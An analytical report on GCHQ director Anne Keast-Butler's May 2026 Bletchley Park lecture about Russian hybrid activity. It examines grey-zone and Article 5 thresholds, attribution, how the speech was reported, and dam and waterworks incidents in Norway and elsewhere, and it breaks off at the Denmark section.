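# The GCHQ Director's May 2026 Warning of "a Space Between Peace and War" with Russia

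## What GCHQ is and what hybrid activity means

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British agency for signals intelligence, which is drawn from communications and other electronic signals. It also advises government, businesses and the public on keeping information secure. On 27 May 2026 its director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave a public lecture at Bletchley Park, the agency's wartime home. She said that Russia was scaling up its daily hybrid activity against the UK and Europe in "a space between peace and war". The Indian news site ThePrint (2026) published the full text in *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*. Much of the warning depends on terms that governments use loosely and on a legal boundary that states have never defined exactly.

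### The British agencies

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ two functions. The first is to monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them, and to extract information from encrypted material. The power to interfere lets the agency disrupt an opponent's equipment as well as listen to it. The second function is to advise on languages, cryptography and the protection of information. GCHQ may intercept and interfere only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people outside the British Islands, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. Under the Act, the director must ensure that GCHQ discloses nothing beyond what its work or criminal proceedings require, which partly explains why a director's speech contains few details that an outsider could check.

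The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that deals most with the public. The government created it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and MI5. It publishes security guidance and helps organisations limit the harm and restore their systems after an attack.

The National Cyber Force, which the government set up in 2020, carries out offensive cyber work. According to its *About us* page, its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI6 and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Its commander reports jointly to Keast-Butler and to the general who commands the military's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command. The force counters serious threats in cyberspace, while the NCSC builds the country's resilience to them. It carries out operations every day but does not publicly confirm what happens in them, and it says a target may never realise why its systems are failing.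 Keast-Butler's own agency therefore takes part in the contest she describes, but the public record covers mostly the Russian side.

MI5, formally the Security Service, protects the UK against threats such as terrorism, espionage and sabotage. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers secret intelligence overseas. MI5 answers in practice to the Home Secretary, and MI6 and GCHQ to the Foreign Secretary. MI5 officers cannot arrest anyone, so they work with the police when a case may go to court. In a plot to burn down a London warehouse, for example, MI5 and the police would lead the investigation, GCHQ might supply intercepted messages and MI6 might have a source abroad. If hackers broke into a water company, the NCSC would help the company recover. The division of work is loose in practice, and MI5's *Our partnerships* describes joint teams with both MI6 and GCHQ.

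### Hybrid activity and the grey zone

Hybrid activity means hostile acts, such as hacking, sabotage and disinformation, that a state or its proxies keep below the level of open war. The grey zone is the range of hostile conduct between ordinary peacetime rivalry and armed conflict. The House of Commons Defence Committee, on the page for its inquiry *Defence in the Grey Zone*, adopted a definition based on coercive acts that "fall below perceived thresholds for military action". The word "perceived" matters because an attacker has to guess where the other side's threshold lies. Paul Wyatt, a senior Ministry of Defence official, made the same point to the committee in March 2025, describing adversaries doing harm "in a manner they judge is below the Article 5 threshold", the point at which NATO's mutual defence promise applies, according to the UK Defence Journal article *UK officials urge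 stronger deterrence against hybrid threats*.

Three cases give an idea of the range:

- **Hacking.** In July and September 2022 attackers hit state and private networks in Albania, a NATO member. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations.
- **Sabotage.** British authorities have arrested numerous amateur saboteurs and spies whom the Kremlin ran remotely, according to The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'*.
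- **Seabed.** In April 2026, The Record also noted, Britain disclosed that it had tracked a Russian submarine operation near critical seabed infrastructure and forced it to retreat.

As far as Britain has disclosed, the submarines did not cut anything. Officials often use the term "hybrid activity" for this kind of surveillance and preparation as well as for actual damage.

They also disagree about where the category ends. Tóthová and Engel (2026), in *EU response to hybrid threats*, a briefing for the European Parliament, place hybrid threats below the threshold of armed conflict. NATO, in *Countering hybrid threats* (2026), includes the use of regular forces and lists annexation among Russia's hybrid strategies. The Dutch institute Clingendael, in *Hybrid threats*, concluded that the term has no unambiguous definition. The research institute RAND Europe, in evidence to the UK Parliament,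 described people using "grey zone" and "hybrid threats" interchangeably. Organisations that count "hybrid attacks" may therefore be counting different things.

### The legal line

The United Nations Charter contains two thresholds. Article 2(4) bars member states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack. The United States has long rejected that distinction, but most international lawyers accept some gap between the two.

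A state whose hostile acts fall short of an armed attack thus denies its victim the clearest legal ground for a military response. Those acts may still be unlawful. Arson is a crime in any country, and international law forbids coercive interference in another state's internal affairs, even without force.

NATO's founding treaty also relies on the phrase "armed attack". NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025) explains that, under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. The duty to help arises once an ally has suffered such an attack and has requested or consented to collective action. Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even then, their decision on 12 September was conditional on proof that the attack came from abroad,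 and they confirmed it on 2 October after a briefing on the investigation.

Article 4 is much easier to invoke. Any ally can call for consultations when it believes its territory, independence or security is under threat. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) lists nine uses since 1949. The latest two were in September 2025, when Poland invoked it after Russian drones entered Polish airspace and Estonia invoked it after three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace.

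Neither article triggers an automatic response. On 20 November 2026 three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incident probably an intentional provocation. The Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Без статьи, но с советом* ("Without the article, but with the council") that Poland first considered Article 4, then settled for an emergency meeting of NATO's council, which has less political weight. On 1 December the allies still had no consensus on how to respond, according to *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. NATO can also act without either article. After ships damaged cables in the Baltic, it began a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry, which Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, cited as an example in Ukrinform's *Cognitive warfare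 plays crucial role in countering hybrid threats*.

Cyberattacks are even harder to classify. NATO has stated since 2016 that hybrid actions could lead the allies to invoke Article 5, and at their 2021 summit in Brussels the allies added that many smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. Under the wording Digital Watch quotes in *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*, the alliance's council decides "on a case-by-case basis". The allies have not published a scale of damage or said how many small attacks would amount to an armed attack, over what period, or whether one state would have to be behind them all.

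Lawyers usually compare the consequences of a cyberattack with those of a conventional weapon. That works tolerably well if a hack causes an explosion, but it gives much less guidance if the hack shuts down a country's banks for a week and injures no one. According to Wiedemar's *NATO Article 5 collective defense in cyberspace*, the attacks on Albania are the only cyber campaign against a NATO member that prompted major public discussion of Article 5, and the allies did not invoke it.

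Some of the vagueness is deliberate. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that leaving "armed attack" undefined keeps adversaries from knowing exactly where the threshold is (openparliament.ca). But an adversary who does not know where it is may cross it by mistake, which is one form of the miscalculation that Keast-Butler warned about.

### Office computers and operational technology

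The law gives a lot of weight to the consequences of an attack, so it matters greatly which computers the attacker reaches. Office computers store and move information. If intruders get into a power company's email or billing system, the company may lose data, money and working days, but the electricity can keep flowing.

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves, turbines and substations. A typical controller takes a sensor reading, such as the water level behind a dam, compares it with a set value and signals a motor to open or close a gate. Operators watch the process on a screen and can use it to change the settings. An intruder who gains control of that screen may not need sophisticated malware, because the equipment responds to the same commands the staff use. In December 2015 intruders took over operators' workstations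 at Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers one after another, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

Control equipment is often easy to abuse once someone can reach it. Engineers designed much of it for closed networks, so many controllers carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Some owners later connected the equipment to the internet for remote maintenance and left weak passwords in place. The equipment may stay in service for decades, and installing a security update can mean stopping the plant.

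However, hackers need more than access to a control system to cause a disaster. Mechanical safety valves, alarms and staff who can switch to manual control limit the damage, and destroying a turbine takes far more knowledge of the plant than switching off a pump. A report that hackers "accessed the control system" can describe anything from looking at a screen to wrecking machinery.

An attack confined to office computers can have physical effects too. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its main fuel pipeline as a precaution after criminals locked its business computers.

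### The steps of attribution

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, stated with some degree of confidence. Investigators may establish only that a break-in took place, or they may be able to name the officers responsible.

| Who investigators blame | What the judgement means | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown hackers | Someone broke in, and nobody can yet tell who | Access logs, changed settings, leftover malicious software |
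| A pro-Russian group | The attackers act in Russia's interest, with or without direction from the state | A public claim, backed by images that only an intruder could have made |
| A group with state ties | Russian officials give the group money, tools, targets or protection | Payments, messages, shared servers or personnel |
| A Russian state unit | Members of a military or intelligence service carried out the attack | Methods and servers that match the unit's earlier operations, intercepted messages, named officers |

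The hardest step in attributing an attack is usually linking a pro-Russian group to the Russian state. Hackers gain attention by claiming attacks, and some exaggerate what they did or take credit for an ordinary fault. State officers can also pose as volunteers or copy another group's tools to mislead investigators. Technical traces may show which servers an attacker used without showing who chose the target. Governments often depend on intercepted messages or human sources to establish that, and they rarely publish this evidence.

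State support also varies in degree. In *CYBERUK 2024*, a speech to a security conference, Keast-Butler (2024) said that Russia had earlier "simply created the right environments" for such groups, but was now "nurturing and inspiring" them and, in some cases, seemingly coordinating physical attacks. Encouraging a group is very different from giving it orders. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for the acts of private people if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government may therefore have good reason to blame Russia politically for a group's attacks but lack the evidence to treat them as acts of the Russian state.

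### What each kind of evidence can show

Government statements can draw on intercepts and agents that outside researchers don't have, but readers usually have to take the conclusions on trust. Official silence doesn't show whether a claim is true. MI5's principle is to neither confirm nor deny claims about its operations, even false ones, because a single denial would make every later silence look like a confirmation. Agency heads also speak to persuade, as Keast-Butler did when she used her lecture to press businesses to improve their security immediately.

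Forensic reports by security companies and national response teams can reconstruct how intruders got in and what they changed, in enough detail for other specialists to check. The reports provide weaker evidence about who ordered the intrusion.

Criminal courts set a higher standard of proof and let the defence challenge the evidence. Most types of MI5 intelligence can be used as evidence in a trial, although the law allows prosecutors to withhold sensitive details. A conviction can establish who lit a fire and sometimes who paid for it, but the defendants are only those the police caught, and they may know little about whoever recruited them. At sea, tracking data can show that a ship was above a cable when the cable broke, but not whether the crew dragged the anchor on purpose.

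Incident counts are the obvious evidence for a claim that attacks are increasing, but they are easy to misread. A count can rise because attackers are more active, because victims report more, or because the organisation counting has widened its definition of an incident. Researchers who study escalation can use past crises and war games to show how leaders have tended to react to provocations, but they cannot reliably estimate the odds that a particular hack or severed cable will lead to war.

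## What Keast-Butler said and how it was reported

Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first Annual Lecture in the Fellowship Auditorium at Bletchley Park, a manor house about 45 miles north-west of London. Her audience included computing experts, diplomats, journalists and senior officials. Brian Sims wrote in *Security Matters* magazine that the director will use the lecture each year to set out the agency's view of the threats and show how GCHQ is countering them.

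Keast-Butler had led GCHQ since 2023, after serving as deputy head of MI5, according to The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*. She told the audience that heads of intelligence agencies rarely speak in public, though they now do so more often than before. Her predecessor, Jeremy Fleming, spoke in Canberra five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine (*Director GCHQ's speech on global security amid war in Ukraine*, 2022). An article from Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, calls public speeches by agency heads a significant trend in British intelligence.

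Much of the lecture drew on the career of Alastair Denniston, GCHQ's first director. In January 1939 he wrote to Newnham College, Cambridge, asking for its best talent, and months later he moved his codebreakers to Bletchley. Keast-Butler used the story to argue for early preparation. She did not predict another war, though a listener could easily infer that she expected one. The closest she came to predicting one was when she spoke of "preparing for potential escalation".

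Most of the speech was about technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing, satellites and encryption. The passage on Russian hybrid activity takes up roughly 160 of about 2,500 words in the text ThePrint published, and Keast-Butler introduced it as "one example" of how new technology and current threats meet. Editors focused on different parts of the speech. LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good* led with AI, Reuters' *UK and allies have narrowing window to stay ahead in tech race* (2026) with technological competition, and UK Defence Journal's *UK says nearly 500,000 Russian troops killed in Ukraine* with the Russian death toll.

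### The passages on Russia

Keast-Butler's central claim is that Russia "is scaling up its daily hybrid activity against the UK and Europe". She gave no amounts or dates that would let a reader check the increase. She might have meant more operations, more ambitious ones, a wider range of targets or all of these. The word "daily" describes how often Russia acts but not how much harm it does, since it could cover both a hacker testing a company's passwords and a saboteur setting fire to a warehouse.

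The Record's headline changed the phrase to "daily attacks", which is a stronger claim. A survey ship that maps a cable every day, for example, is engaged in hybrid activity but has not attacked anything.

Keast-Butler then said Russia was "relentlessly targeting" critical infrastructure, democratic processes, supply chains and public trust. She did not say how often Russia succeeded. Success against some of these targets is also much easier to check than against others. Engineers can establish whether an intruder changed the settings at a power plant, but it is much harder to show that a campaign of false stories reduced public trust, since trust can fall for many other reasons.

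Keast-Butler said GCHQ was protecting the cables and pipelines around Britain by exposing Russia's intent, motives and underwater capabilities. She said little about what Russia had done on the seabed and did not claim that it had cut a British cable. Publicity can protect a cable if Russia wants to be able to deny an operation, because a crew that knows the Royal Navy is watching can no longer count on going unnoticed.

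She also said GCHQ was disrupting Russian attempts to smuggle Western technology. The Associated Press (AP) article that SecurityWeek published as *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI ‘an Unstoppable Force’ and Warns About Russia* reported this as an accusation of "stealing technology". Smuggling need not involve theft, since a smuggler can buy a microchip and break the law only by shipping it to Russia in breach of sanctions. The Record was closer to her meaning when it referred to networks that smuggle sanctioned technology.

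Keast-Butler made her gravest accusation briefly, saying that GCHQ was "countering reckless sabotage and assassination attempts". The context makes it clear that she blamed Russia, but she named no victim, place or date, and did not say how many attempts there had been or whether anyone had died.

Keast-Butler named no incidents in the passage. Much of the coverage mentioned the alleged hacking of power plants and dams in Sweden, Poland, Denmark and Norway, but AP supplied this as background. Authorities in those countries had made the allegations in the preceding months. These cases may well be examples of what she had in mind, but she did not mention them, so her speech cannot count as British confirmation of them.

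An intelligence agency has good reasons to withhold such details. If GCHQ published the number of Russian operations it had detected, Russian officers could compare it with the number they had carried out and learn how many GCHQ had missed. But Keast-Butler was more specific in her 2024 speech to the CYBERUK conference, where she called Russia and Iran "immediate threats" and China "the epoch-defining challenge", and described how Russia's relationship with hacker groups had changed. She did not mention those groups in 2026, so the 2024 speech is more informative about who directs pro-Russian hackers.

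### The warning about miscalculation

Keast-Butler warned near the start of the speech, well before the passage on Russian hybrid activity, that "the risk of miscalculation is as high as I've ever seen it". She had just described an era of uncertainty, contested geopolitics and fast-changing technology, and mentioned her three decades in national security.

Keast-Butler did not say who might miscalculate. A Russian commander could misjudge how Britain would respond to a severed cable, or a British minister could mistake an accident for an attack. The warning could also apply to China or Iran, which she mentioned elsewhere in the speech. UK Defence Journal reported it as a risk "between states", a reasonable reading but more specific than her words.

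"As high as I've ever seen it" means that the risk equals the highest level Keast-Butler remembers. It may have been equally high before, for example in the weeks around the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Her three-decade career began only in the mid-1990s, so she was not comparing 2026 with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 or with the autumn of 1983, when some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack.

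This was a personal judgement by someone with unusually good access to secret intelligence, and she did not present it as a measurement. GCHQ wanted people to hear it. The agency included the sentence in the extracts it released before the lecture, as Reuters' *Britain faces 'moment of consequence' as threats from adversaries mount* (2026) shows.

### Did she say the West could lose?

AP reported that Keast-Butler said the West "risks losing the conflict in cyberspace" unless citizens, companies and governments treated cybersecurity with much greater urgency. AP did not put those words in quotation marks, although it quoted her directly more than a dozen times in the same article. The text in ThePrint has no such sentence.

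AP had used almost the same wording before she spoke. Associated Press' *Chief of communications intel agency says Russia is relentlessly targeting UK* (2026), a preview based on the advance extracts, opened by saying that Britain and its allies "risk losing a conflict in cyberspace". Reuters also wrote a preview from extracts but said only that Britain and its allies faced a challenge to stay ahead. The most likely explanation is that an AP journalist condensed several of her lines into one, and the summary was then carried over into the report of the speech. That report changed "a conflict" to "the conflict", which makes it sound as if the fighting has already started.

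Three lines in the speech come closest to AP's summary:

- **"A narrowing window".** Keast-Butler said that, in technology and data, the UK and its allies had a narrowing window "to stay ahead". That implies they are still ahead. AP linked the remark to China, and she did not connect it to Russia.
- **"Ten times more urgent".** This was her demand for cybersecurity across society. She did not say how anyone would measure the urgency or what would happen if people ignored her.
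- **"Without armour".** She wanted Britain to prepare so that "we're not walking onto the frontline without armour". Her first piece of practical advice after this was that people should replace their passwords with passkeys, which let them log in using a credential stored on their own device.

These lines support a warning that Britain could fall behind if it fails to act. But AP's sentence combines a technology race with China and a campaign of hostile acts by Russia, and neither has an agreed end point. AP's sentence is also gloomier than the speech. Keast-Butler described the partnerships of Britain's adversaries as strained and full of distrust, and near the end she said she was confident that Britain could "meet this moment of consequence".

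The claim became starker as other outlets repeated it. Citing The Washington Post, the Russian-language outlet RTVI reported in *ИИ как оружие* ("AI as a weapon") that Britain might suffer defeat "because" Russia was increasing its hybrid activity in the grey zone. The statement about hybrid activity is a quotation from the speech, but the warning of defeat appears to come from AP's paraphrase, without the condition that defeat would follow only if people neglected cybersecurity. RTVI also attributed the "daily hybrid activity" to Russia and China together, although Keast-Butler had attributed it to Russia alone.

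### Differences between the published versions

GCHQ published an official text on its website, labelled "as delivered", as Professional Security's *GCHQ on cyber, AI* noted. That is the version to use when the exact wording matters. ThePrint's text, which it called "unedited", has at least one obvious slip (a missing "that" in the sentence about AI cyber defence) and differs slightly from what reporters quoted.

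| Subject | ThePrint's text | Wording elsewhere | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | "Russia's attempts to smuggle Western tech" | "Russia's efforts to smuggle Western tech" | Reuters, LBC |
| Hacking | "fending off its cyber attacks" | "fending off cyber attacks" | Reuters, LBC |
| Seabed | "intent, motives and underwater capabilities" | "intent, motive and underwater capabilities" | SecurityWeek, HeadTopics |
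| China | "a tech superpower" | "a science and tech superpower" | The Record, LBC |

Some of these differences probably arose because speakers depart from their scripts and because reporters worked partly from the advance extracts. Only the second difference bears on Russia's responsibility. In the version with "its", she explicitly attributes the cyberattacks to Russia, while in the shorter version readers have to infer this from the context. None of the variants adds a number, an incident or a prediction of defeat.

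### Half a million dead

Keast-Butler also said that "new intelligence" showed that almost half a million Russian soldiers had been killed since the conflict in Ukraine began. This is the only figure in her passage on Russia, and it does not measure how much hybrid activity Russia conducts elsewhere.

In a report that the aggregator site HeadTopics reprinted as *Britain at a moment of consequence amid hybrid attacks, spy chief warns* (2026), Reuters noted that neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes casualty figures and that each accuses the other of exaggerating enemy losses. Western officials and analysts agree only that each side has had hundreds of thousands of people killed and wounded. Keast-Butler did not explain how GCHQ arrived at its figure or give a margin of error. An agency might combine intercepted Russian reports, records of payments to bereaved families and battlefield estimates,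 but each method can miss deaths or count some twice.

Keast-Butler's figure of "almost half a million" Russian dead is roughly consistent with a later British one. In December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli (2026), said in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* that Russia had suffered over 1.6 million casualties, including more than 600,000 dead, and was losing 50,000 soldiers a month, dead or wounded. At that rate, Russia would have suffered about 315,000 casualties in the six months or so between the two speeches. If the share of deaths was the same as in the war as a whole, roughly 118,000 of those soldiers died. Adding them to Keast-Butler's figure gives a total a little over 600,000. However, the two figures may well come from the same assessment and would then share any error in it.

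Keast-Butler's remark that Putin was "going backwards on the battlefield" was true of some months in 2026, but not of the year overall. Metreweli said that Russia had lost more ground than it gained in some months but had taken 0.3% of Ukraine during the year.

The losses may also help explain Russia's hybrid activity. Metreweli said that Russia, frustrated at the front, had responded by attacking Ukrainian civilians and trying to deter the countries that support Ukraine. If she is right, failure on the battlefield gives Moscow a motive to put more pressure on the rest of Europe. Keast-Butler discussed the losses and the hybrid activity side by side in her speech but did not connect them.

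### Where "between peace and war" came from

Keast-Butler did not coin the phrase, and the idea is older than any of the British speeches. In December 2024 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the alliance was not at war but not at peace either. A year later, in her first public speech as head of MI6, Metreweli (2025) gave the idea its current British wording: "We are now operating in a space between peace and war" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*).

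Metreweli also explained more clearly what she meant by Russia's grey-zone tactics, though neither she nor Keast-Butler gave numbers. She listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, drones near airports and military bases, aggressive activity at sea, state-sponsored arson and sabotage, and propaganda. Most are acts that police or a navy could investigate, whereas Keast-Butler mainly listed the things under threat.

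In April 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, used the phrase in a speech in Glasgow. FutureScot's *Nation states behind majority of ‘nationally significant’ cyberattacks* reported that he placed the internet in the contested space "between peace and war" and called cybersecurity "the home front". He said Russia was applying lessons from Ukraine beyond the battlefield. He also said that the number of incidents the NCSC handled was "fairly steady", which fits poorly with his director's claim a month later that Russia was scaling up. According to RTVI, he told the conference that the figures made it easy to think the country was under siege and should admit defeat, but that this was wrong.

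Keast-Butler presented the idea as one shared by the three agencies. She reminded her audience that they had heard from "Ken and Blaise" at the end of 2025 and said that the agencies saw the world in similar ways. She also echoed other language of Metreweli's. Metreweli had said that intelligence must drive action and that action must deliver advantage, and Keast-Butler said that GCHQ worked with MI5 and MI6 so that intelligence was "delivering action, and action is unlocking advantage". Officials who repeat each other's slogans have probably agreed on a message, so the spread of the phrase does not show that each agency reached the same conclusion on its own.

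### Later warnings from MI5 and MI6

The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, gave his annual threat update at the agency's London headquarters on 13 October 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *UK spy chief* summarised his message as a warning that Iran and Russia were ramping up hybrid campaigns in Britain. The warning, from an agency that investigates plots on British soil, supports Keast-Butler's view that Russian activity is increasing. McCallum also said that AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", which does not imply that either side is ahead.

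Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess criticised McCallum's update in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*. They approved of its call for a response from the whole of society and did not accuse him of exaggerating, but they thought the update "only scratched the surface" of the threat from online echo chambers, in which algorithms keep showing people views they already hold.

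Metreweli gave the most recent warning on 5 December 2026, at the Doha Forum in Qatar. She recalled her phrase of a year earlier and said that the threats had since sharpened. She predicted "a world of unpeace" on "an escalatory path" for 2027. She also expressed some doubt about the vocabulary, saying that officials talk of "hybrid" or "sub-threshold" acts but people feel terror and uncertainty.

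Metreweli explained why miscalculation is likely, which Keast-Butler's speech did not. She argued that in an open war everybody knows they are at war, and military doctrine governs how armies behave. No doctrine or established norms cover hostile acts below the threshold of war, so a government can struggle to know when and how to respond.

She had a recent example. A few days earlier, Russian officials had circulated what they said was the transcript of a conversation between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The two leaders supposedly discussed prolonging peace talks as part of a plan to isolate Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană reported in *Șefa MI6 asigură că Marea Britanie nu urmărește "înfrângerea strategică" a Rusiei* (2026) that British and French officials called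 the transcript a fake, while senior Russian figures threatened retaliation over it. Russia also summoned the British and French ambassadors, according to Infokava's *MI6 chief says Russia has 1.6m casualties, steps up sabotage in Europe*. Anyone in Moscow who believed the transcript would have been making decisions based on a British plan that did not exist.

Metreweli addressed Moscow directly in the speech. She said Britain neither wanted nor planned to inflict "strategic defeat" on Russia, and that the West was not inevitably heading for major conflict. Kahawatungu's *MI6 chief accuses Russia of sabotage, assassinations and cyber attacks* explained that this reassurance mattered because, over the previous five years, some Western politicians and military figures had made careless remarks implying that they wanted the Russian state to collapse. But she also warned that Britain must be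 ready for "escalation and confrontation", Infokava reported.

Keast-Butler also said that Russia had failed to sway elections in Moldova, Armenia or Serbia despite large-scale covert interference. This qualifies her list of targets, since it shows that Russia can put a great deal of effort into undermining "democratic processes" and still fail.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

The heads of these agencies have access to secret material, so they can compare many incidents at once, including failed plots that never became public. If Russian operations increased in early 2026, Keast-Butler was among the first who could have noticed.

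The four officials are not independent sources, however. Horne's organisation is part of GCHQ, and Keast-Butler said that the agencies pool their insights and share intelligence, so a mistaken report could influence all four. Their agreement is still useful evidence, because MI5's investigations in Britain and MI6's agents abroad can reveal different parts of the same Russian operation, but it is weaker than agreement among four independent sources would be.

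The agencies can also benefit from a frightening picture of the threat, because they compete with other parts of government for money and depend on Parliament for their legal powers. In her 2025 speech, Metreweli asked for the public's "trust and support". Keast-Butler did not ask for a larger budget or new powers, and her most direct appeal was to businesses, which would have to pay for better security themselves. Even so, she was describing a danger that her own organisation exists to fight.

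Officials have another incentive to raise the alarm. An intelligence chief who fails to warn of an attack may face a public inquiry, while one who warns of an attack that never happens can say the warning helped to prevent it. But agencies need ministers and allies to believe them, and too many false alarms would weaken that trust.

According to the Reuters report in HeadTopics, Russia has routinely denied carrying out cyberattacks or attacks on critical infrastructure, and its embassy in London did not immediately respond to the speech. Such denials are weak evidence of innocence, since a state that sponsors sabotage would also deny it.

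The press coverage contained little criticism of what Keast-Butler said about Russia. The Stack mildly criticised her call for urgency, noting that GCHQ itself had been looking for a chief information security officer in February on a salary of £90,000. Keast-Butler anticipated the objection that the public had heard such warnings many times before. She conceded that her message "may sound familiar" but said she was now giving it "with utmost urgency" because the latest AI models were rapidly finding weaknesses in widely used technology. That is a reasonable answer about cybersecurity in general, but it does not help anyone judge whether Russia has become more active.

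The agencies' past record gives reasons for both trust and doubt. In early 2022 the British and American governments warned repeatedly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. On 17 February the Ministry of Defence published a map of the routes that Russian forces might take, including an advance on Kyiv from the north. Moscow denied planning to invade, and some European governments were sceptical. Russian troops crossed the border a week later and did advance on Kyiv from the north. But many Western officials expected the capital to fall within days, and it did not.

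The failure dates from September 2002, when the British government published a dossier, based on the work of its Joint Intelligence Committee, stating that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and could deploy some of them within 45 minutes of an order. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Lord Butler's 2004 review concluded that the dossier had left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was, and that the reporting behind the 45-minute claim had come into doubt. In 2016, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry found that the government had presented its judgements with unjustified certainty.

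Outsiders could check much more of the 2022 warning than of the claims about Iraq. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian camps, people near the border filmed the convoys, and the prediction was specific enough for events to prove it right or wrong within weeks. The most important claims about Iraq rested on a few human sources whom nobody outside the agencies could question. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and did not find the weapons, but this did not change the British government's mind.

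As with the Iraq dossier, readers cannot see the intelligence behind Keast-Butler's claim that Russia is "scaling up". The claim is also less definite than either of the earlier warnings, so it would be hard for later events to prove it wrong. British officials can be more precise. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC assesses that by 2028 attackers will "likely" be using AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. On the standard scale used by British intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent. That forecast gives a date, a type of attack and a rough probability, so in 2028 people outside the agency will be able to compare it with what happened.

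## What governments said about attacks in Norway, Denmark and Sweden

News reports on Keast-Butler's warning also mentioned attacks on infrastructure in Poland, Norway, Denmark and Sweden. Polish investigators published detailed technical findings about the attacks on energy sites in their country. The public record for the other three countries consists mainly of statements by officials, who described the damage fairly openly but said little about how they had identified the attackers.

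| | Norway | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of attack | 7 April 2025 | Late December 2024 | Spring or mid-2025 |
| Target | A dam at Bremanger | A small waterworks near Køge | An unnamed heating plant in the west |
| Physical effect | Valves open for four hours | Up to 450 households without water, one burst pipe | Nothing serious |
| Date officials publicly blamed a group tied to or favouring Russia | 13 August 2025 | 18 December 2025 for a named group (an unnamed one in January) | 15 April 2026 |

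### Norway: the Bremanger dam

The intruders at Bremanger, in western Norway, used a control panel's remote-access connection to change its settings. The valves stood open for four hours and released about 500 litres of water a second, according to *Risiko 2026* (2026), the annual risk report of the Norwegian National Security Authority (NSM). The total, about 7,200 cubic metres, would fill nearly three Olympic swimming pools. The water level stayed well below flood capacity, Water Power Magazine reported, and nobody was hurt. The intruders had exploited a weak password, according to *Safeguarding society's digital backbone*, an article by the Norwegian risk management company DNV.

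The dam's valve was open for four hours before anyone noticed, but little depended on it. Antoniuk, in *Norway police believe pro-Russian hackers were behind April dam sabotage*, reported that the dam serves fisheries and is not part of the power grid. Bryant (2025), in The Guardian article *Norway 'Pro-Russia cyber actors' took over dam, says spy chief*, wrote that it produces electricity, which appears to be a mistake. Norway gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so Bryant's readers would naturally take the hack for an attack on the national supply.

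In May 2025 NSM publicly urged Norwegian organisations to improve their security because it had seen activity against operational technology. Officials did not publicly connect the dam with Russia until 13 August, when Beate Gangås, head of the Police Security Service (PST), spoke at Arendalsuka, an annual political festival. She described "a change in activity from pro-Russian cyber actors" and gave Bremanger as an example (Adomaitis and Fouché, 2025, *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*).

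Reporters made the accusation stronger as they repeated it. "Pro-Russian" describes whose side the hackers are on, but the Reuters headline called them "Russian hackers", which describes their nationality, and Bryant wrote that Norway had formally attributed the attack "to Moscow", which means the Russian state. Gangås gave reporters some reason to go further than her exact words. She said in the same speech that "our Russian neighbour has become more dangerous", and she told Reuters that she was going public partly to prevent Russia from launching more attacks. *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness in the ICT security*, a notice from Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, also quotes her as describing "measures and methods that Russia utilises". She clearly held Russia responsible in some sense, but she did not say that anyone in the Russian state had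 ordered the attack.

PST later described the case more narrowly in its *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), which attributed the operation to "a pro-Russian hacktivist group", meaning hackers who present themselves as political activists. It called the operation unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage. PST defines a proxy as someone without formal ties to a government who acts on its behalf or in its support, "knowingly or unwittingly". Under that definition, a group can be a Russian proxy even if nobody in Moscow has ever contacted it.

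PST has not published its evidence or named the group. Antoniuk noted that a group calling itself Z-Alliance had claimed the attack in April, and the police said that a video of the intrusion appeared on Telegram the day it happened. PST was also investigating a second attack on a Norwegian industrial system, which it considered connected to the first. Havtil reported that the location remained undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the site was more important than a fish-farm dam.

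### Denmark: the waterworks near Køge

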